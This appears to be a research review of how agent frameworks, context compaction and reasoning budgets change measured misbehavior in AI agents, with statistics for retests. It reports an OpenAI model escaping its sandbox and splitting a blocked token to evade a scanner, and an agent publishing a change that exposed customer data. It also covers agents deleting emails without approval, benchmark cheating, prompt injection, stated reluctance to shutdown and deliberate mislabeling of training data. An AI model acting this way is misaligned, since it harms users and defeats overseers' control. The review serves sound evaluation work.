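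He then changed map-reduce so that every call received the options, and tested it on at least 200 questions per model. Opus 4.6 had scored 89.0% bare and 75.0% under the original map-reduce, and it scored 87.5% under the repaired version. GPT-5.2 recovered much less, with scores of 82.2%, 67.7% and 73.5% respectively. Across the four models whose scores had dropped substantially, the repair recovered between 40% and 89% of the loss.

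Question format also affects safety results when no agent framework is involved. Gringras gave five models the same 220 questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. The share of safe answers on the bias questions rose from 83.0% in multiple-choice form to 99.2% in open-ended form, mostly because many of those questions have no determinable answer and a model writing freely can say so. Resistance to sycophancy rose from 33.7% to 53.3%. General-knowledge scores fell from 85.4% to 76.2%, so lenient grading of open answers does not explain the safety gains.

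In this smaller experiment, map-reduce made almost no difference when the format stayed the same. That is hard to reconcile with GPT-5.2's loss of nearly nine points even with the options restored. The experiment used 60 to 90 questions per benchmark, too few to rule out a difference of several points for any one model, so format probably explains most of the drop for some models and less than half for GPT-5.2.

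Graders can introduce the same kind of error. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 7.0 points lower on multiple-choice benchmarks in the reasoning framework, largely because the share of its answers that the software could not read rose from 3.7% to 11.9%, and Gringras counted unreadable answers as unsafe. With those answers excluded, its score barely changed. In another check, map-reduce raised needless refusals by 32.1 points when measured with a keyword grader, but by only 1.2 points when a model acted as judge.

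In *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, his account of the project, Gringras says he became interested after an exercise in late 2024. Government-backed testers from the US, the UK and Singapore ran the same math benchmark on the same model and got different results because they processed the output differently and set different length limits. He acknowledges that many tests for scheming or deception are already open-ended, so the gap between formats may not apply to them.

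Switching frameworks could also change the test itself. Suppose a test hides an opportunity to falsify a record in the middle of a long email, and the new framework summarizes long emails before the model sees them. If the summary omits the opportunity, the measured misbehavior rate will fall even though the agent is no more honest. In the notation r(M, C, S), the tester meant to change only C but changed S as well. Testers should therefore check what text reached the model in each framework before comparing results.

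### What a framework tells the model

Gringras found that the wording of the framework's own prompts also changed scores, an effect that format does not explain. He ran 300 bias questions through chains of extra steps whose prompts ranged from neutral to insistent about checking for bias. The neutral chain changed scores by between −3.4 and +0.7 points. The most insistent one lowered all six models' scores, by 2.3 points for Opus 4.6 and 22.0 for Mistral. The losses came on questions whose passage settles the answer, where models reconsidered and abandoned correct answers. On truthfulness questions, similar prompts about common misconceptions helped, raising Llama's score from 69.0% to 87.7%.

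Adding a safety review step to a framework might therefore make one kind of error more common and another less common. This suggests that the decision to retest should depend more on a framework's built-in instructions than on its number of steps, which is consistent with the large effects that some system prompt passages have on scheming.

Gringras tested simple frameworks. His registered plan gave the reasoning framework a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad, but he ran it without tools to isolate the effect of its structure. He also tried three commercial or open-source frameworks on 50 questions each. A plain pass-through in LangChain gave the same answers as the bare model, a three-agent review in CrewAI raised the score by 12 points, and a handoff between agents in OpenAI's Agents SDK lowered it by 6. With 50 questions, a 6-point drop is a difference of three answers, so these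 checks mainly show that the effects he found can appear in real software.

He also built the test software mostly with Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest overall safety score of the six models. His main conclusions held when he dropped Opus from the analysis, but this doesn't rule out that the software favors Opus's style of answer.

### Five science agents and 50 chemistry requests

Lee and colleagues tested five complete agents that other researchers had built for scientific work, each with its own prompts, tools and workflows. They sent 50 harmful chemistry requests from an existing benchmark to four OpenAI models, first without an agent and then inside each agent. They tried each request three times and counted it as successful if any of the answers was harmful. The table gives the results for requests sent as written.

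| Model | Bare | CACTUS | ChemToolAgent | Biomni | STELLA | DrugAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2% | 4% | 20% | 24% | 2% | 72% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4% | 8% | 8% | 14% | 4% | 50% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 10% | 14% | 10% | 8% | 8% | 28% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 4% | 2% | 4% | 4% | 2% | 4% |

Each of the 50 requests accounts for 2 percentage points, so differences of two or four points mean little. The large differences are real, but their size depends on how compliance is counted. Averaged over single attempts, GPT-5.2 complied 1.3% of the time without an agent framework and 50.0% of the time in DrugAgent, an odds ratio of about 74. The odds ratio is about 126 if a request counts as complied with when at least one of three attempts gives a harmful answer.

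The frameworks' effect on compliance did not track their effect on ability. GPT-5.2 answered 62% of a set of hard science questions correctly without a framework, 76% in STELLA and 28% in DrugAgent. STELLA made it no more compliant, while DrugAgent made it far more compliant. ChemToolAgent raised both ability and compliance, so an operator can't assume that a framework with good task scores has left the model's refusals unchanged.

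GPT-6-Luna, the newest model, looks steady in the table, but refusals don't explain its low figures. It explicitly refused 46.0% of the requests on its own and 8.7% in DrugAgent, according to a keyword detector, yet harmful answers were rare in both cases. Many of the other replies evidently failed to satisfy the judges for some other reason, and a more capable model might not fail in the same way. All three judges were prompts to GPT-5.5, and no chemist checked whether the answers would have worked. Adaptive attacks, in which software keeps reformulating a request based on the model's earlier replies, raised GPT-6-Luna's compliance in all five agents.

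Lee and colleagues switched off external tools or memory in STELLA and Biomni to find which component weakened the refusals. Under attack, this changed compliance by at most six points, whereas the complete frameworks had raised it by 26 to 54. The refusals were still weakened without the tools, so the prompts and the workflow remain possible causes. However, the researchers note that removing a component also tends to break other parts of a framework, so this evidence is weaker than it might appear.

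### Why the two findings are compatible

Much of the disagreement comes from the experiments measuring different things. Most of Gringras's questions had a correct or neutral answer that a model could get wrong, and a framework that gives a model more time to think doesn't obviously make that answer more or less likely. Lee and colleagues measured only refusals of harmful requests, which are known to be sensitive to the framing of the request.

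The two experiments mostly agree where they overlap. Gringras's fourth benchmark included 125 requests that a model should refuse. Llama 4 Maverick refused 88.1% of them on its own and 62.3% under map-reduce, the same kind of change that Lee and colleagues found. The benchmark also had 375 harmless requests, and map-reduce made models less likely to refuse those too. GPT-5.2, for example, wrongly refused 57.2% of them on its own and 26.6% under map-reduce. The combined score improved because most of the requests were harmless, so a model that refused less of everything scored higher.

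Averaging explains some of the remaining difference. In 10 of the 20 pairs that Lee and colleagues tested, compliance with requests sent as written stayed the same or fell slightly, and in another four it rose by four points or less. The increases of ten points or more came from three of the five agents. Both experiments are consistent with most combinations of model and framework changing little and a few changing a great deal. An equivalence test on the average would pass many of the dangerous combinations along with the harmless ones.

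### Harmful tasks and planted instructions

Larger benchmarks of complete agents show the same unevenness. For *AgentHazard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,653 tasks in which each step looks like ordinary work but the steps together cause harm. They ran the tasks in three frameworks and had a model judge the full record of each run. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B carried out the harm in 57.8% of tasks in Claude Code, 64.1% in OpenClaw and 74.7% in IFlow.

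Of the six models tested in both frameworks, three did worse in OpenClaw and three did worse in Claude Code, although the paper's text describes OpenClaw as consistently riskier. Moonshot's Kimi-K2 had a misbehavior rate of 24.6% in Claude Code and 71.1% in OpenClaw, while its successor, Kimi-K2.5, had a rate of 78.3% in Claude Code and 50.0% in OpenClaw. An operator who chose Claude Code based on the Kimi-K2 results would have been using the riskier framework after upgrading to Kimi-K2.5.

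Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessRisk*, looked at planted instructions. Each of their 128 cases gives the agent a legitimate task and hides an attacker's instruction in something it will read along the way, such as a web page or a setup guide. They tested 14 pairs of model and framework, three times per case, and the attacker succeeded in between 12.6% and 80.9% of runs. Four of the models ran in all three frameworks:

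| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 37.3% | 65.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 12.6% | 23.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 55.2% | 65.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 26.8% | 14.8% |

The safest model in the table is GLM-5.2 in Nanobot and MiniMax M3 in the other two frameworks. GLM-5.2 finished its legitimate tasks about equally often in OpenClaw (95.3%) and Nanobot (92.9%), so its lower misbehavior rate in Nanobot isn't explained by getting less done. The difference between its misbehavior rates in the two frameworks is an odds ratio of about 8. Repeated runs of the same model and framework typically varied by two to four points, far less than the gaps between frameworks. The judge, GPT-5.4, agreed with automatic checks of attack success in 89.7% of a sample, which is good enough for gaps of this size but not for small ones.

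Attackers did best when the task was to set up the framework, because an instruction to loosen a security setting looks like part of that task. In 4% to 24% of runs, depending on the pair, the attacker's influence also persisted in memory, settings or installed extensions. An attack can therefore cause configuration drift by itself, leaving an altered agent that nobody has tested.

The largest of these studies, *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), tested 11 models in up to five coding frameworks, for a total of 51 model-framework pairs and 86,496 runs. Each of its 212 risky tasks has a harmless twin that exercises the same skills. The study scored a pair only on risky tasks whose twin it completed in all four attempts, so that an incompetent agent would not look safe. Programs checked whether the harm had happened, for instance by looking for a leaked secret in the logs of the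 server that would have received it. A task counted as harmful if the harm occurred in any of four runs, so the reported rates are higher than the rates for a single run.

Claude Opus 4.8 did harm on between 20.9% and 28.7% of tasks across four frameworks. The rate for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 ranged from 28.4% in Mini-SWE-agent, a minimal framework, to 77.0% in OpenAI's Codex, though it completed 96.2% of the harmless versions of the tasks in both. The researchers conclude that the choice of framework matters more for strong models than for weak ones, but that depends on whether the change is measured in percentage points or odds. The harm rate of the small model Qwen3.5-4B differed by 8 points between its best and worst frameworks, about the same as for Opus 4.8. Because Qwen's rates were around 90% or higher, its odds ratio was about 5, compared with 1.5 for Opus.

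The researchers trace some of the harm in Codex to its system prompt, which tells the agent to keep going until it has fully resolved the request. In one run, Kimi-K3 noticed that a requested change would expose customers' data and considered pausing. It published the change anyway, reasoning that it had been told to work autonomously and never ask for approval. In another Codex run, the same model decided that the instruction didn't justify ignoring safety, and it stopped.

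The prompt alone can't explain GLM-5.3's unusual rate in Codex, because every model gets the same prompt and the others' rates there were within about four points of their ranges elsewhere. The researchers switched off the approval steps in Codex and Claude Code so that the agents could run unattended. A business that leaves those steps on should see less harm.

Four of the 55 possible pairs are missing because the researchers never ran GPT models in Claude Code or Claude models in Codex. Each framework discards the other company's hidden reasoning when it sends the conversation back to the model, so the model would lose its earlier reasoning at every step. Claude Code's idle-session bug had a similar effect on Claude. A customer who connects a model to a competitor's framework could have this problem permanently and never see an error message.

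### Unprompted misbehavior after a switch

An operator can learn little from these studies about whether an agent will start falsifying reports when its framework changes. Neither Gringras nor Lee and colleagues measured unprompted misbehavior, and *AgentHazard* and *HarnessRisk* deal with harmful tasks and planted instructions. Even the deception tasks in *V3AST-Bench* begin with a user's request or a planted misleading signal. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* is an exception, but it covers only two frameworks.

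An audit by Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) is the closest of the new studies. Its 210 tasks cover areas such as finance, health care and office work, and the user asks for nothing improper. Each task permits certain tools and records, makes plausible but forbidden ones available, and limits what agents may tell one another. Hidden logs record every step, and the researchers score how well the agents kept to these limits from 0 to 1, weighting serious violations more heavily.

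Liu and colleagues ran three models both in OpenClaw and in the framework made by the model's own developer. The two Claude models behaved better in Claude Code than in OpenClaw, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring 0.43 versus 0.34 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scoring 0.53 versus 0.38. GPT-5.4 behaved worse in its developer's framework, scoring 0.34 in Codex and 0.53 in OpenClaw. All three completed more of their tasks in their developer's framework. Liu and colleagues attribute GPT-5.4's lower score to the many additional actions it took in Codex, which gave it more chances to cross a line. Treating the developer's own framework as the safe default would therefore have been a mistake for GPT-5.4.

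The scores are not misbehavior rates, because an agent loses points for opening a record it didn't need, even if it was only careless. The researchers also kept their audit rules hidden, so an agent sometimes had to infer its limits. In most violations, the agent used a suitable tool on the wrong records. Deliberately misreporting the work is a different kind of act, and the audit does not show whether its rate changes with the same settings.

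A connection is plausible because a framework's prompt usually says how independently the agent should act, and Järviniemi and colleagues found that such instructions matter. But a model must recognize a harmful request to refuse it, and an agent that invents a test result has received no such request.

Suppose a business moves a model with a measured 1% misbehavior rate to another agent framework. An odds ratio of 1.5, like the gap between Opus 4.8's best and worst frameworks in *V3AST-Bench*, would raise the rate to about 1.5%. An odds ratio of 8, like the gap between GLM-5.2 in OpenClaw and in Nanobot, would raise it to about 7.5%. Nobody has shown that either ratio applies to unprompted misbehavior, and the switch could also lower the rate.

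## What longer contexts and larger reasoning budgets do to misbehavior

An operator can change an agent's behavior without changing its framework by letting it work or reason longer. Products often have settings for both, and a company can change the default overnight, as Anthropic did with Claude Code's effort level. A longer context window or run affects how much the agent does and how well it retains its instructions. A larger reasoning budget affects how it chooses each step, and often how many steps it takes.

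### Longer runs and the chance of an incident

Suppose an agent has a probability p of misbehaving at each step, and the steps are independent. The chance of at least one incident in a run of n steps is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p, the chance of an incident at each step, is 0.1% regardless of run length, a 10-step run has a 1.0% chance of at least one incident, a 100-step run has a 9.5% chance, and a 1,000-step run has a 63% chance.

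Real steps are probably not independent, because some tasks offer far more temptation than others. Suppose one run in ten involves a situation where the risk is 1% per step, and the other nine carry no risk. The average risk is still 0.1% per step, but the chance of an incident is 6.3% in a 100-step run and only about 10% in a 1,000-step run. A developer therefore can't use the formula to work out the rate in long runs from the rate in short ones.

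The risk may also grow as a run goes on. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model trained to work alone for very long periods. In one evaluation, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, but it followed the public benchmark's instructions for participants, which were to post results on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox meant to keep it off outside systems, then posted the results. Earlier models had given up at the same barrier. A test that stopped after half an hour would have recorded no incident.

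In another case, the same model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a scanner blocked its access token, the model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running. OpenAI concluded that each step can look acceptable even when the whole sequence is not. A grader that scored each step separately could have counted no misbehavior.

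OpenAI had not seen these failures in its tests before deployment. It paused access, built new tests from the incidents, added a monitor that follows the whole run, and then restored limited access. The post gives no misbehavior rates, and the model was new, so the post can't show how a longer run would affect a model whose weights stay the same. But OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well in long runs, and that training them to remember kept the new model aligned for longer.

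### Instructions that fade and goals that drift

As a conversation gets longer, models seem to stop obeying prohibitions sooner than they stop carrying out required actions. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026), Mistral Large 3 obeyed prohibitions 73% of the time at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25. It carried out required actions, such as including a status line, 100% of the time throughout. Some models from other companies showed the same pattern, though less severely.

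A likely reason is that a required status line appears in every reply, so the model keeps seeing examples of its own compliance, while obeying a prohibition leaves no examples to imitate. If so, a developer who checks only that an agent still formats its reports correctly after 25 turns learns little about whether it still obeys prohibitions.

*Drift No More?* (2025) reports that models' drift from users' instructions leveled off over long conversations, and that reminding the model of its goal lowered the level. If drift usually levels off, a test of moderate length would capture most of it. But Mistral's compliance was still falling at turn 25, so developers would need to check whether drift levels off for each model.

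In *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), agents managed a simulated stock portfolio for 30 steps. Their system prompt told them to maximize profit, while stakeholders sent messages pressing them to cut emissions instead. The older GPT-4o-mini drifted from its goal, but the newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, barely drifted.

The researchers then had the newer models take over a portfolio after GPT-4o-mini had drifted from the original goal. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the goal. The contents of a long context can therefore matter more than its length. When a product switches models mid-session, the new model receives a history that tests of fresh sessions don't include. The experiment had only ten runs per condition, and a similar one in a simulated emergency room suggests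 that the effect depends heavily on the setting.

A user can also build up to a harmful request over several turns. *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) uses 157 sequences of office tasks, most of which start with harmless file edits and later ask for a change that would make a file unsafe. Across nine models, the agents made the unsafe change in 44.4% of cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate, 20.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had the highest, 92.9%. These rates measure harmful compliance, and the overall figure doesn't separate the effect of the earlier turns from the model's willingness to make the same change when asked without the buildup.

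### Rules that drop out of summaries

When a session nears the limit of the context window, most agent frameworks have a model summarize the work so far, then replace the conversation with the summary. Developers call this compaction.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent running OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion, but not to act until the user said so. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction and a message telling it to continue, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. The summary had kept the user's instruction in only 25 sessions, and 28 of the 30 violations came from the other 75:

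(75/100 × 28/75) + (25/100 × 2/25) = 30/100

The agent broke the rule in 37% of the sessions that had lost it and 8% of those that had kept it. Some of the rise may come from the message to continue, which the agent received only after compaction. Repeating the rule in that message reduced violations from 30 to 13.

The deletions were unprompted misbehavior, since nobody asked for them. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) studied something closer to harmful compliance, in which an agent receives a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, and a user later asks it to break the rule. Seven models never complied while the rule was in their context. After one compaction, they complied 30% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

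Chen also varied parts of the setup that a product team could change without touching the agent's own model:

- The model that writes the summary. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs with its own summaries and in 53% with summaries by DeepSeek's model.
- The place where the rule is stored. Compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in a system message that the framework preserved. It added 50 percentage points when the rule was a user instruction and 45 when it was a memory entry.
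- The length of the summary. Cutting the limit from 300 words to 15 reduced the share of rules that survived from 88% to 23%.

Chen deliberately used a tight word limit in the main experiment, so ordinary products may lose fewer rules. Even after compaction, the models rarely broke general safety norms, such as refusing to disclose a customer's Social Security number. Violations of company-specific rules rose by 50 points, compared with 6 for safety norms. An operator's own restrictions are therefore the most vulnerable, and the model's developer may never have tested them.

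Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied much longer runs, including a benchmark in which agents had to recreate a program from scratch under three rules against cheating, such as not copying the original. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73.

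The researchers also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which summaries kept 81% of users' instructions. Wang and colleagues found an average of only 17%, but most of their summaries came from smaller open-weight models, and they inserted the instructions into long stretches of unrelated text. Even in the real sessions, summaries lost about 36% of the instructions about how to work or what to leave alone, compared with 6% of the descriptions of what to build.

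An ordinary performance test could easily miss this. Salle and colleagues varied the number of tokens (word fragments) at which compaction starts. At 160,000 tokens, the two GPT models compacted their contexts 15 to 28 times per run on average. At 380,000, they and Opus 4.6 averaged at most two compactions per run. The task scores of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed, because agents could see what they had built by rereading their own files, which did not contain rules stated only in the deleted conversation.

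However, an agent that loses a rule doesn't necessarily break it. Salle and colleagues found that agents started cheating before the first compaction, so lost rules can't explain why they started. They suggest that cheating may partly cause the omissions, since an agent that is already breaking a rule has little reason to include it in a summary.

Enlarging the context window postpones compaction, so rules stay in the context for longer, but prohibitions may have less influence on the agent as the conversation grows. Chen found that GLM-5.1 never broke a rule in an uncompacted conversation of 5,900 tokens, which is too short to show what happens at several hundred thousand. A framework can avoid some of this trade-off by copying rules into every new context. When Wang and colleagues extracted users' instructions and added them to each summary, more than 90% of the instructions survived.

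### Experiments that vary the reasoning budget

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) varied the same models' reasoning budgets using phrases such as "think harder", token limits or built-in effort levels. One test asked the models how they felt about being switched off. As reasoning grew longer, the share of answers that accepted shutdown fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4, rose from 72% to 76% for OpenAI's o3, and stayed at about 71% or 72% for DeepSeek R1. The odds of objecting to shutdown with longer reasoning were about 1.7 times the odds with shorter reasoning for Sonnet 4, and about 0.8 times for o3.

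The trend on the shutdown questions was the clearest among 15 safety tests, so Gema and colleagues focused on it. Most of the other results were flat or noisy. The test measured what models said about themselves, not what they did. Sonnet 4 tended to deny having any preference when reasoning was switched off, but with a large reasoning budget it often described a reluctance to be shut down, while questioning whether that reluctance was real or simulated. An odds ratio from such a questionnaire is weak evidence about how often an agent would resist a real shutdown.

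Other results suggest that reasoning helps models follow instructions. Menon and colleagues changed an agent's system prompt partway through a session, switching its goal from profit to cutting emissions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal without extended reasoning, but usually did with it. Reasoning also made Gemini 2.5 Flash more resistant to the drift it inherited from GPT-4o-mini. But when agents had to recognize for themselves when to change goals, Sonnet 4.5 struggled to make the change with or without extended reasoning. Switching reasoning on is also a bigger change than moving from medium to high effort.

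More reasoning might also change how consistently a model fails. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that recurs each time the model attempts the same question, and variance is the part that differs between attempts. Suppose two agents each fail 20% of the time on a set of ten tasks. If one always fails the same two tasks, its error is all bias. If the other fails each task at random on 20% of attempts, its squared bias is 0.2² = 0.04 and its variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so variance accounts for 80% of its error.

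Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Variance accounted for more of the error when a model happened to reason longer or take more actions, even among attempts at the same question. Raising the reasoning budget had a much smaller effect in the opposite direction, making errors slightly more consistent for every model except Sonnet 4. So a model that spends a long time on a problem may be doing so because it is confused, and a larger budget doesn't necessarily make it more erratic.

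The study covered wrong answers, failed code and questions about safety, so it doesn't show whether unprompted misbehavior follows the same pattern. If it does, a developer would have to repeat each test situation many times, especially those that lead to long runs.

A token budget can also change a measured rate if it is too small for the model to finish. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) asked models to label transcripts in which another AI had refused an instruction. The correct label was "non-compliant", but the prompt said that developers would use transcripts with this label to train future models not to refuse. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 50.0% of calls with a 10,000-token output limit and in 74.4% with a 32,000-token limit. The lower limit cut off some calls before the model answered.

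The odds ratio is about 2.9, yet the model may have been just as inclined to mislabel at both limits. Unreadable answers similarly lowered Gemini 3 Pro's safety score in Gringras's reasoning framework. The increase would still matter to a company that uses the labels, because it would receive wrong labels where it had received no labels before. A developer who compares two budgets should therefore report unfinished runs separately and not count them as good behavior.

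The reasoning-budget experiments by Gema, Hägele, Menon, and their respective colleagues used models from 2025 or earlier, which are old by the field's standards. Opus 4.8 is newer, but its result mostly concerns answers that were cut off.

System cards would be the natural place to publish newer figures. In July 2026, Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 "our most aligned model to date" based on an automated audit of its behavior, ranking it ahead of Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. Because that ranking compares models, customers can't use it to judge whether Opus 5 behaves better or worse at its highest effort level than at its lowest. Gema and colleagues recommend testing safety across the full range of reasoning lengths, and developers could report the results in a simple table of misbehavior rates by effort level.

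### Rates per step, per run and per task

A larger reasoning budget can raise the misbehavior rate per run without making the agent worse at getting a job done safely. Suppose an agent misbehaves independently in 0.1% of steps at any effort level. At medium effort it takes 25 steps and succeeds half the time, and at high effort it takes 45 steps and succeeds 90% of the time. The user reruns it after each failure.

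| | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents per step | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Runs with an incident | 2.5% | 4.4% |
| Average runs per finished task | 2 | 1.1 |
| Average steps per finished task | 50 | 50 |
| Tasks with an incident | 4.8% | 4.9% |

A developer who compared misbehavior rates per run would conclude that high effort was nearly twice as risky, but comparing rates per finished task would show almost no difference. The conclusion would change if the larger budget also made each step safer or riskier, and both effects have appeared in experiments so far.

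Longer runs likewise raise the rate per run, even if the risk at each step stays the same. Whether they raise the rate per task depends on how people use them. If a user once split a job into ten runs of 100 steps and now does it in one run of 1,000, the chance of an incident over the whole job stays at 63%, provided the steps are independent. If users start giving the agent jobs that are ten times larger, the rate per task rises because the tasks have changed. Fading instructions and lost rules, by contrast, make later steps riskier, so they raise the rates per step, per run and per task.

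A retest trigger should therefore use the misbehavior rate per task, counting everything from the user's request until the work is finished or abandoned, including retries. A step is too small a unit because misbehavior may be visible only across several steps, as in OpenAI's case of the split token. A run is a poor unit because changing the effort level or the context window changes how much work fits into one.

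To apply this, a developer would run the same tasks in the old and new configurations and have a grader read each run from start to finish. Tasks that are possible only in the new configuration belong in a separate group because there are no old results to compare them with. The tasks must also match those that users assign in length and number of compactions, and they must include the operator's own rules. A test of 20-minute tasks would be weak evidence of how an agent behaves when users leave it running overnight.

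The rate per step is still useful for finding the cause. If the rate per task rises while the rate per step stays the same, the agent is probably taking more steps, and a limit on run length may be enough. If the rate per step rises toward the end of long tasks, the developer should check whether the agent still has its instructions in its context.

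## Whether a retest can detect a change in a rare behavior

An agent that completes 100 test tasks without misbehaving may still have a misbehavior rate of up to about 3%. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no misbehavior in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a rate of 3%, 100 clean runs happen about 5% of the time, so 3% is roughly the highest rate that testers can't rule out with the usual 95% confidence. The upper limit after n clean runs is about 3/n, so showing that a rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs.

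A retest is harder still, because testers have to compare two rates, both of them uncertain.

### How many runs a comparison takes

Suppose the old configuration has rate p₁ and the new one has rate p₂. The number of runs that testers need in each configuration is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, counting errors in both directions, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For a rise from 1% to 2%,

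n = 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.01² ≈ 2,300

Detecting a doubling from a low starting rate p takes roughly 23.5/p runs per configuration. A rise from 0.1% to 0.2% therefore takes about 23,500 runs to detect, and a behavior ten times rarer needs ten times as many. The size of the rise matters even more. Starting from 1%, detecting a jump to 10% takes about 100 runs per configuration, but detecting a rise to 1.3% takes almost 20,000.

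*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a report on testing agents after changes, estimates API fees at 1 cent to $1 for an ordinary trial and $5 to $15 for a complex run of a frontier agent. The report's own 7,605 trials cost $227, about 3 cents each. The table's totals use these March 2026 prices, cover both configurations, and exclude grading and human review.

| Doubling to detect | Runs in total | At 3 cents a run | At $1 | At $10 |
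|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 390 | $12 | $390 | $3,900 |
| 1% to 2% | 4,600 | $140 | $4,600 | $46,000 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 47,000 | $1,400 | $47,000 | $470,000 |
| 0.01% to 0.02% | 471,000 | $14,000 | $471,000 | $4.7 million |

A leading laboratory can afford most of the retests in this table for an occasional release. At $10 a run, very few companies could afford the retest in the third row every time they edit a system prompt.

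The formula also assumes the runs are independent, which they usually aren't. Testers often write 100 situations and run each one 23 times, and runs of the same situation tend to turn out alike. If the correlation between two such runs is 0.1, the variance of the measured rate grows by a factor of 1 + 22 × 0.1 = 3.2. Testers who draw fresh situations for each configuration would then need more than three times as many runs.

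### Why finding no difference proves little

With 500 runs of each configuration, testers would miss a doubling from 1% to 2% about three times in four. A result of "no significant difference" from such a test is therefore very weak evidence that the rate hasn't doubled. Smaller tests would miss the change even more often.

In an equivalence test, the developer chooses a margin beforehand, and the new configuration passes only if the data rule out a difference in misbehavior rates larger than that margin. Since only increases in misbehavior matter, the developer can use a non-inferiority test, which needs to rule out just an increase larger than the margin.

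Suppose the old configuration misbehaves in 10 of 1,000 runs and the new one in 17 of 1,000. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.3 to +1.7 percentage points. The difference isn't statistically significant because the interval includes zero. If the equivalence margin is one point, the new configuration doesn't pass an equivalence test either, because the interval extends beyond one point. The right verdict is "inconclusive", which Bhardwaj makes a formal third result alongside pass and fail.

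Companies and researchers often describe compressed models, which are smaller copies that cost less to run, as equivalent to the original. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 such claims and found that none stated a numerical margin in advance. Singh also found that in 128 of 145 comparisons where the compressed model and the original had identical accuracy, the two got different questions right. An agent's misbehavior rate could likewise stay at 1% while the misbehavior changes from careless summaries to deleted files.

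The margin has to be fixed in advance, like the stopping limit in the sample plan for new tools. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) derives its margins from the data, so it doesn't use them to declare equivalence. In one replication, the estimated effect was −0.08 standard deviations, but the data ruled out only effects larger than about 0.43, so the paper treats the result as inconclusive.

Sloppy work can make an equivalence test easier to pass, whereas it usually makes a test for a difference harder to pass. The FDA's guidance on non-inferiority trials of drugs warns that sloppy work can make two different treatments look alike. A grader that overlooks half of all misbehavior, or scenarios that the model recognizes as tests, would help a worse configuration pass. Testers should therefore include a configuration that they know to be worse, such as one with a prompt that provokes misbehavior,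 and check that it fails the test.

### Margins for rare behaviors

Gringras's margin of two percentage points was reasonable for models that gave unsafe answers 27% of the time, where it lets the odds of an unsafe answer grow by about a tenth. At a tested rate of 1%, the same margin would let the rate triple. At 0.1%, it would let the rate rise about twentyfold, to 2.1%, and about 150 runs without misbehavior would be enough to pass.

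Rare behaviors therefore need margins stated as ratios, such as "less than double the tested rate". Ratios also have a better chance than absolute differences of carrying over from test scenarios to ordinary use, although nobody has confirmed that they do. The two settings have very different background rates, and the FDA's guidance says that relative measures of a drug's effect may be steadier than absolute differences when background rates differ between populations.

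If the rate has not changed, the runs per configuration needed for an 80% chance of showing that it has grown by less than a factor of k are approximately

n = 2 × (1.64 + 0.84)² × (1 − p) / (p × (ln k)²)

At a tested rate of 1%, a margin of three requires about 1,000 runs, a margin of two about 2,500, and a margin of 1.5 about 7,400. At 0.1%, each margin requires ten times as many runs.

A ratio can't serve as the threshold when the original test found no misbehavior, because twice zero is zero. The developer has to set a ceiling on the rate instead, such as one in 10,000. By the 3/n rule, showing with about 95% confidence that the rate is below that ceiling takes 30,000 runs without misbehavior.

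### Small changes that add up

Suppose a developer accepts a change only if it less than doubles the odds of misbehavior, and five changes in a row each multiply the odds by 1.3. Each change passes, but together they multiply the odds by 1.3⁵, or about 3.7. A rate that starts at 1% rises to 1.3%, 1.7%, 2.2%, 2.8% and then 3.6%.

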